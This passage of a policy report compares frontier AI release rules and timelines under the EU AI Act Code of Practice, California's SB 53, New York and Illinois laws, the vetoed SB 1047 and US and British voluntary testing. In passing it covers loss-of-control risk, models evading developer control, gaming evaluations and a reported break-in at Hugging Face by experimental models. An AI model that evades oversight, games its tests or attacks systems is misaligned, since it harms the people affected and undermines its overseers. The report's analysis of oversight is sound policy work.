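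This schedule puts two tests in the first three weeks, when the model is weak, and leaves a gap of 37 days before the last one. It also has no test during the further training after 31 May, so the developer would need other trigger points for that period, such as the start of internal use on 15 June. The Code sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum interval between them. A company could choose a single test at the end of the main run and try to justify it, but only promising to repeat evaluations would not satisfy a requirement to describe and justify the trigger points.

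### The full assessment and the outside evaluators

Before release, a signatory must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It may reuse earlier results that still apply to the model.

Under the EU Code, every company must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. China's filing tests leave out the first three, and the questions they use to test refusals are plain requests. The Code requires testers to draw out as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could, for example by training it further or giving it tools. Testers should also have access, where appropriate, to the version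 with the fewest safeguards, and must check how well the safeguards withstand attempts to break them.

Samwald and colleagues give companies much more freedom in judging risk from the results. A company must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it may use words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of figures. Two companies with identical test results could therefore reach different conclusions and both follow the Code.

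Besides running its own tests, a signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators examine the model for each systemic risk. Evaluators are not independent if they depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. They need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any trade secrets they see. The company chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice to the AI Office. It may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without their permission, so it cannot secretly train the model to do well on them.

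The Code allows two exceptions. Under one, a company needs no outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The new model must score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not add materially to the risk, and must not introduce any materially different way of causing harm. A new frontier model will seldom qualify, since developers usually build one to outperform the last, but a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model often could.

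The other exception covers a company that searches early and still finds no suitable evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company may then go ahead without one, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter because few organisations have expertise in, say, both biological weapons and AI testing. It keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also gives a company in a hurry some reason not to search hard.

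Time is the harder constraint. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods, and outside evaluators must also have adequate time. For a release on 1 September 2027, that testing would have to start by 4 August. If the developer first held a 20-business-day public call for evaluators, the call would have to open by 7 July. That schedule leaves no time to choose among the applicants or fix anything they find. Allowing two weeks for fixes would move the opening to 23 June, eight days after the company's staff start to use the model.

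### The company's own decision

After the assessment, the company decides whether to go ahead, without the AI Office or the outside evaluators taking part. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to develop the model, use it or release it only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If it finds the risks unacceptable, or foresees that they soon will be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the model again.

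The rules on criteria limit this freedom somewhat. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond what the model has reached. The company must also allow a safety margin in case the model improves after the test, the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or the safeguards fail. No provision fixes the size of the margin or where a tier begins.

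The framework must explain whether input from governments or other outsiders affects the decision and, if so, how, but a company could answer that it does not. Measure 4.2 is therefore formally a release condition. It makes a signatory's careless launch easier to challenge, because the company has written down its own standard. But a company can set a lenient standard and still comply, so the measure protects the public only as well as that standard does.

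### The Model Report and its updates

A signatory explains its decision in the Safety and Security Model Report. The report describes the model, the test results and the safeguards, and gives a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable. It must state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check whether a score means what the company claims. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

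The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company releases the model. The company may take up to 15 business days longer if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any information about major changes in the general state of AI risk, such as a new training technique. It need not contain the full test results or the samples. For the example model, the complete report could arrive on 22 September, three weeks after the public release. On launch day, officials would have the company's conclusion but might not have the evidence for it.

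Even if the report arrives on 1 September, officials have no time to read it before the launch. The Code sets no minimum period between the report and the release, whereas the Chinese procedure requires a provider to wait until officials have finished. To object before the launch, the AI Office would have to rely on what it already knew from the notice, the framework and its conversations with the company.

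The AI Office receives the full report, apart from anything that national security law requires the company to withhold. The public may see much less, because a signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

After release, the company must update the report when it has reason to believe that the justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained tools, a serious incident has occurred or better test methods have appeared. Normally the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this. But if the company itself changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish a new full assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available to users. Suppose the developer wants to let the example model operate bank accounts from 1 November 2027.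 If that materially changes the risk, the assessment must be complete by that day. The AI Office, however, receives the update within five business days of the company approving it, and may again have to wait up to 15 business days. If the company approves the update on Friday 29 October, the office may not see it until 5 November, four days after customers started using the new feature.

A company must also send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. A company that releases a stronger model every few months may rarely have to send an update, but it must send a first report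 for each new model.

After release, the company must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in rare cases such as a discovery that would itself increase the danger. A model's publicly known faults can therefore force the company to do a new assessment it had not planned.

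### The example model's calendar

The dates below assume that the developer of the example model has signed the safety chapter and gives notice on the last permitted day. They do not account for public holidays.

| Date | What is due | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Notice to the Commission | Article 52 |
| 15 March 2027 | The company approves its framework | Code |
| 22 March 2027 | The AI Office has the framework | Code |
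| March to August 2027 | Lighter tests at the chosen trigger points | Code |
| Before 1 September 2027 | Full assessment, including outside evaluation | Code |
| 1 September 2027 | Model Report, or interim report, with the AI Office | Code |
| 22 September 2027 | Last day for the complete report after an interim one | Code |
| 1 March 2028 | First six-monthly update, unless an exception applies | Code |
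| 1 September 2028 | Yearly review of the framework, if nothing has required one earlier | Code |

If the developer gave notice on 1 February, the day it approved the plan, the framework would be due on 1 March. A company that gives notice promptly therefore has less time to write its framework, though most large developers already have one to build on. The Code sets separate deadlines, ranging from two to 15 days, for reporting serious incidents.

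The deadlines apply to release in the EU, so a company that missed one could launch elsewhere first and release in Europe later. Publishing the weights does not reduce the main duties. The guidelines exempt some open-source models from documentation requirements, but not models with systemic risk. The developer would therefore have to assess the example model before putting its weights on the EU market, whereas in China it could probably publish them without any filing.

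### Companies that have not signed

The Act binds developers whether or not they have signed the Code. Meta, which did not sign, must notify the Commission of a model above the threshold on the same terms as Google, which did. Article 55 requires both to evaluate such models and reduce their risks. A developer that has not signed must show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies, the phrase the Commission uses for xAI's duties under the chapters xAI did not sign.

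The Commission has not made the Code's calendar a rule for companies that have not signed it. If the developer of the example model had not signed, its only fixed date before release would be 15 February. It could choose when to test and would not have to send a Model Report on 1 September, but it would be less certain that officials would accept its choices. It would need enough records to convince them later that its methods matched the state of the art. The Code is likely to influence that judgment, because it is the most detailed account of good practice that the Commission has approved, and CSET describes its safety chapter as a possible minimum standard. A company that never used outside evaluators, for example, should expect to explain why.

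### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The AI Office spent that year helping developers comply, as EUbusiness reported when the guidelines appeared. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models, order recalls and impose fines. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, a month before the example model's release.

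Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so the maximum for the largest developers is hundreds of millions of euros or more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, whom the site quotes, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks businesses are more threatened by an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance. That seems plausible for frontier models too, since a developer can lose customers during a few weeks off the market and struggle to win them back.

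The AI Office used its new powers within a month to send its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

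The requests concern duties that apply throughout a model's life, and Mondaq mentions no question about the timing of notices. Mätzler observes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Under the rules for AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company need not answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. For models, Article 91 lets the Commission require documents that show compliance, with a deadline and a warning about fines. If the information is insufficient, for example because a company held back its test results, the AI Office may run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92.

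By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 describes the replies as being about safety and security, but Mondaq links a group of the same size to training data. A request for information does not establish that a company has broken the law. Virkkunen told reporters that the Act covers a model's whole life and that the Commission was guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. That guidance could matter as much as any fine, because the Code leaves most of the testing schedule to the companies. In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

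The AI Office has other ways to learn that a developer has not notified it of a model or has not run a test. Since August, people who work for a developer have been able to report the company anonymously through a secure inbox, and Help Net Security describes a separate channel for companies that build products on another company's model. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a dangerous model now has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Employees are probably the best source on a model in training, since customers and outside scientists seldom see one before release.

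## California, New York and Illinois: a published report by the day of release

In California, developers publish their report on a new model on their own websites, and no official has to receive it first. Companies that sign the EU Code, by contrast, give their fullest account to officials, and the public may see only a summary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

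### Which models and developers the law covers

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP must therefore notify the European Commission but has no duties in California. The count includes later training by the same developer, so updates can push a model over the threshold even after release.

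A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up whose revenue passes that mark during 2027 would not become a large developer until 1 January 2028. Only large developers must assess and report on catastrophic risk. The section on penalties also names only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that published nothing.

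### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A smaller company's report could be one page long and not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

A large developer must also summarize in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. It need not use outside evaluators, and if nobody outside the company tested the model, it can state that in the report.

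The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision. A cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model at each step seems to fall outside this definition, as does the manipulation of large populations, which signatories of the EU Code must assess.

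A developer can put the required information in a system card, the longer document that many companies publish with a new model. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the removal, and keep the removed material for five years. The Code's Model Report must include samples of a model's answers, but California requires only summaries, so a reader may learn that a model passed a test without being able to judge the quality of the test.

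### When a model counts as deployed

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, regardless of how many users there are, whether they pay, or whether the company calls the release a preview. Selling API access and publishing the weights both count as deployment, but use by the developer's own staff does not.

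Giving third parties access primarily to develop or evaluate the model does not trigger the report, so outside testers can work on an unreleased model. Trial programmes are harder to classify. Suppose the developer of the example model gives 20 companies access on 2 August 2027, 30 days before the public launch. The report is due that day if the companies use the model mainly for their own business, but not until 1 September if they mainly look for faults. Many trials do some of both, and the developer makes the first judgment about which purpose is primary.

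SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a change is big enough to require a new report. This is more transparent than the Chinese standard, which leaves "important" updates undefined. But the company sets its own criteria and could decide that new tools or longer periods of independent work by the model do not count as modifications. Smaller developers do not have to write down any criteria.

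No agency reviews the report, and a company can release the model as soon as it publishes the report. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents but has no legal role in the transparency report. The Attorney General can go to court if a report is missing or false, but in practice only after the release.

The law also sets no date or minimum length for testing, so any stricter timetable has to come from the company's own framework.

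### The framework and the value of a promise made in advance

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

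A framework matters more when the report comes only at release, because it gives readers something to compare the report with. Suppose a model helps a tester complete 40% of the steps needed to make a dangerous pathogen. If the company has never set a limit, it can call 40% acceptable on launch day, and nobody can show that it broke a rule. If its framework promised stronger safeguards above 30% and it launched without them, any reader can see that it broke its promise, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The promise can also influence the company during training, because its engineers already know which results will require more work.

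Companies can change the promises in their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year and update as appropriate. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company that raised its limit from 30% to 50% on 25 August 2027 could release the model on 1 September and publish the change as late as 24 September. For more than three weeks, the public would be comparing the new model with a limit the company had already dropped. Signatories of the EU Code have only five business days to send a new version to the AI Office.

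The weakness is greater if the promise was poor to begin with. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company could declare that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

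A large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%.

### The example model in California

The table assumes that the developer counts as large in 2027, which depends on its 2026 revenue. SB 53 sets no deadline for a new developer's first framework. On a strict reading, a company needs one on the day it starts training its first frontier model. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The example model's main run uses exactly that amount, so the model exceeds the threshold only when further training begins.

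| Date | Event | Duty in California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The main run starts | The framework is on the company's website |
| Early June 2027 | Further training takes the total above 10^26 FLOP | No new duty |
| 15 June 2027 | Internal use starts | Confidential summaries of risk to a state office, but no public report |
| 1 September 2027 | Public release | Transparency report |
| 1 November 2027 | The model gains the ability to operate bank accounts | A new report, if the company's own criteria call this a substantial modification |
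| By 1 March 2028 | One year after the framework appeared | Review of the framework |

The public can read the general framework from 1 March but may see nothing about this model for another 184 days. The AI Office would have known about the model since mid-February.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

All three states have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Their timing rules differ in what happens before and after the published report.

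New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. Developers must register with the state from November 2026, WXXI News reported in October 2026 in "NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce". Registration identifies companies to state officials before any release under the new law. SB 53 has no register, so California officials must work out from public information which companies it covers. But registration does not describe a company's next model, so it gives much less warning than the EU's notice. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have prevented the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the amended law relies on disclosure.

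Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit of compliance, beginning in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The timing of the audit does not depend on when a company releases its models. If the example developer's first audit came at the end of 2028, the model would have been on sale for almost 16 months, so the audit would not help anyone decide whether to use it in September 2027. The audit could still affect later releases, and a company that expects auditors has a reason to keep better records from the start.

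California's legislature considered audits too, but lawmakers removed them from SB 53 shortly before the final votes in September 2025, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. A substitute begins on 1 January 2027, when another law, SB 813, sets up independent verification organisations that can assess AI models. The California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

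### Late and missing reports before the law

Before 2026, frontier developers published system cards when they chose to. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August, about six weeks after the launch. Safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI in the meantime, but outsiders can't tell whether this hastened the card.

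The legislature had this sort of record in mind when it passed SB 53. It acknowledged in the bill's findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but concluded that not all of them provided "consistent and sufficient" reporting.

The new rule would have made both delays unlawful if the models were above the compute threshold. That is not certain for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google did not publish its compute figure. The "experimental" label would have been a weak defense, because subscribers were using the model for ordinary work and Google would have had to argue that it gave them access primarily to evaluate it.

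### Disputes over releases in 2026

The best-known complaints under SB 53 come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies' safety commitments, and concern what companies promised and reported, no longer mainly lateness. In February 2026 the group alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cyber risk, and the group said this rating also called for protections against misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those protections for models that could also act on their own over long periods.

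The complaint has led to no known penalty. It shows how much depends on wording, because a company that writes its own rules can later explain what it meant by them. A court could reject that explanation, but only the Attorney General can bring a case.

A second complaint came in September, about a week after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, provides for a risk level from one to three for every new model in each of four categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The level determines the safeguards. The Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview (released in June), GPT-5.6 (July) or Astra.

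OpenAI denies that it broke the law. It assessed these models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the framework's highest level. The company says that the Preparedness Framework is the basis of its work on severe risks and that the newer document explains how that work fits regulators' requirements.

How serious the missing levels are depends mainly on which document contains the promise that the law enforces. If it is the Frontier Governance Framework, the omission is a serious problem, because a large developer must summarise the results of the assessments that its framework requires. OpenAI might have assigned the levels privately, but a summary that omits them would be hard to defend. If it is the Preparedness Framework, the system cards look much more complete, although the Midas Project objects that this framework has no separate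 assessment for loss of control, one of the risks in SB 53's definition.

The law does not directly address a company with two overlapping frameworks. Such a company should at least have to state which framework governs a given release, because frameworks are published so that others can check whether the company follows them.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed the company on 29 September in an investigation into incidents involving its models, while his department continued to monitor the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). The case mainly concerns a cyberattack in July, in which OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a company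 that hosts AI software. OpenAI had not released those models, so no transparency report was due for them.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not the penalty section of SB 53. This may be because SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while the state is asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The suit also seeks $2,500 for each violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, 400 proven violations by one defendant would equal the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single serious violation.

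The suit still bears on the value of publication, because it uses OpenAI's public assurances as evidence against the company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements that it tested its models under strict control, and that it failed to follow its own policies. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the attack (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims.

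### Can publication discipline a developer?

Supporters of the state laws think publication works through reputation and liability. A company that expects customers, journalists and rival researchers to read its report has a reason to test properly and fix the problems it finds. The report also creates a record. Transformer notes that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as "reasonable care" in AI development, even though SB 53 does not itself make companies liable for harm their models cause. A victim's lawyer could show that a company violated its own policy, or that the policy was weaker than those of other companies.

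AEI, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A statute that prescribed particular tests in 2025 might already be out of date, but a duty to publish whatever tests a company runs does not become outdated in the same way. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, which defends California's mix of company-designed methods and public checks, adds that companies hold much of the expertise. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led the state-commissioned study on which SB 53 draws, so the report is partly defending an approach he helped shape.

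ARI finds in SB 53 no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text largely supports ARI, because it gives no agency a routine power to inspect a company's tests before or after a release. It does let the Attorney General sue, require companies to keep the material they remove from their reports, and protect employees who work on the most serious risks from retaliation for reporting violations. Transformer similarly expected violations to come to light almost entirely through insiders.

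The Midas Project's complaints show that outsiders can find some problems without inside help. The group identified the missing risk levels for Astra in about a week, using only public documents. But it could not have discovered a badly run test this way, or a good result that the company got by testing a weakened version of the model.

When a company publishes its report on the day it releases the model, outside readers see the evidence only once the model is available to users. Their criticism can still lead the company to add safeguards or withdraw access, unless it has published the model's weights. SB 53 also does not forbid releasing a model that the report shows to be dangerous. ARI notes that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. The company's own framework might require it to act, but SB 53 lets the company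 decide how strong that requirement is.

The best reply is that the report deters the company before publication, because the company knows it is coming. This is plausible when the framework contains a clear limit and a breach would be embarrassing or expensive. It is much less plausible when the limit is vague and the largest penalty is $1 million, since a delay of a few weeks could easily cost a leading developer more. There is no good evidence so far that the duty to publish has made a developer postpone a release, but developers would usually make such a decision in private.

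The argument has become more pressing because Congress may adopt the states' approach for the whole country. A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would do this and override certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). ARI accepts SB 53 as a good first step for a state but thinks it would be badly inadequate as a national standard. California can amend its law every year, and its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after, while Congress might need years to make the same corrections.

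### Proposals to test models earlier

California's government now wants to require more than published reports. On 18 November 2026 Newsom presented recommendations from four outside experts under which the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). The state would also be able to order an emergency shutdown of a model if its developer will not contain it.

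Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they get more work, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts therefore recommend that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. The same concern could apply to the Illinois audits if companies choose and pay their own auditors.

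Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, about two weeks before his deadline. If they passed the testing requirement in time for the example model, independent testers could begin work soon after 1 March 2027, about six months before SB 53 would require any public report on the model.

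## US testing before release: voluntary so far, with bills to make it binding

Newsom's plan of November 2026 would bring California closer to a rule he vetoed in 2024. The rule was in SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have banned developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 but later dropped it. No American law now makes release conditional on a safety test. Federal officials can test a new model before release only if the developer agrees.

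### Two release conditions that did not become law

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June 2024. From 2027 a new state office would have set the compute threshold and updated it every year. The bill required developers, before training, to write a safety protocol naming the tests they would run and to be able to shut the model down. Before using the model or offering it to others, they had to "assess whether the covered model is reasonably capable of causing a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill banned commercial or public use if there was an "unreasonable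 risk" that the model could cause or enable such harm.

Under these rules the developer judged the risk itself, and no official had to approve a release. The committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime. From 2028, however, a developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor, which comes close to approval by a private body. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a model or order the deletion of its weights, but only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

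The assessment was due before any use, so if the state's threshold for 2027 still covered the example model, the developer would have had to finish it by 15 June 2027, when its own staff start using the model. Under SB 53, the public report is due 78 days later.

Legislators softened SB 1047 in August 2024 but kept the assessment and the ban on release. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system works in a high-risk setting or handles sensitive data. The focus on large models can't be the whole reason for the veto, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 differs mainly in having no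 ban on release and much smaller fines. Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had opposed the earlier bill.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53, California's weaker law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul said that building on California's framework would give the leading technology states a unified benchmark. A shared benchmark also spares companies from following two sets of rules.

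Neither bill tied the word "unreasonable" to a test score. A developer that tested carelessly would have found less risk and felt freer to release its model, and a court would have considered the question only later. Release conditions that companies apply to themselves usually have this weakness. A government tester could correct for it if the government had a right to test.

### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

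The main American testing body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and, more recently, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. By May 2026 the centre had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. That total doesn't show how many tests took place before release, because the centre also evaluates models that are already public, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

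The agreements do not require developers to act on test results. A developer can fix a flaw, dispute it or release the model anyway. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the user's session, and OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. Early access made the test possible by letting CAISI learn how the product worked, but CAISI found the flaws by attacking the released version, so customers had the faulty product for a time.

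The centre has since become weaker. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely models perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the news agency that the administration recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

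Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, or roughly $80 million a year by the news agency's figures. It too needs developers' consent to test their models. In late 2024 the two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and both published their findings. The British institute can't stop a release in any country either, but it can give a second opinion to developers that want one.

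A press report in September 2026 said that Washington had asked to test new models first. If British testers had to wait for the Americans to finish, the two reviews would run one after the other, though they could run at the same time. The British would then see a more finished model but have less time with it. A developer with a fixed launch date might shorten the British review.

### The executive order of June 2026

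On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump cancelled a Biden order that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. He adopted a voluntary version after Anthropic held back Claude Mythos because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that an early draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while technology companies wanted 14. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the text overnight. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day period.

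Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the procedure, according to the full text reprinted in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Agencies develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

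News reports often shorten this to 30 days before public release, but the difference matters when a developer releases a model in stages. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations in April and extended it to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the first group gets the model, which could be months before the public does.

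The order provides for access by "the Federal Government" but does not name an agency that must do the testing. The NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, while the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role. The order also leaves open whether testers get the model's weights, a version without safeguards, or only the access an ordinary customer would have. The type of access affects the result, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. The order gives developers some protection by making access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

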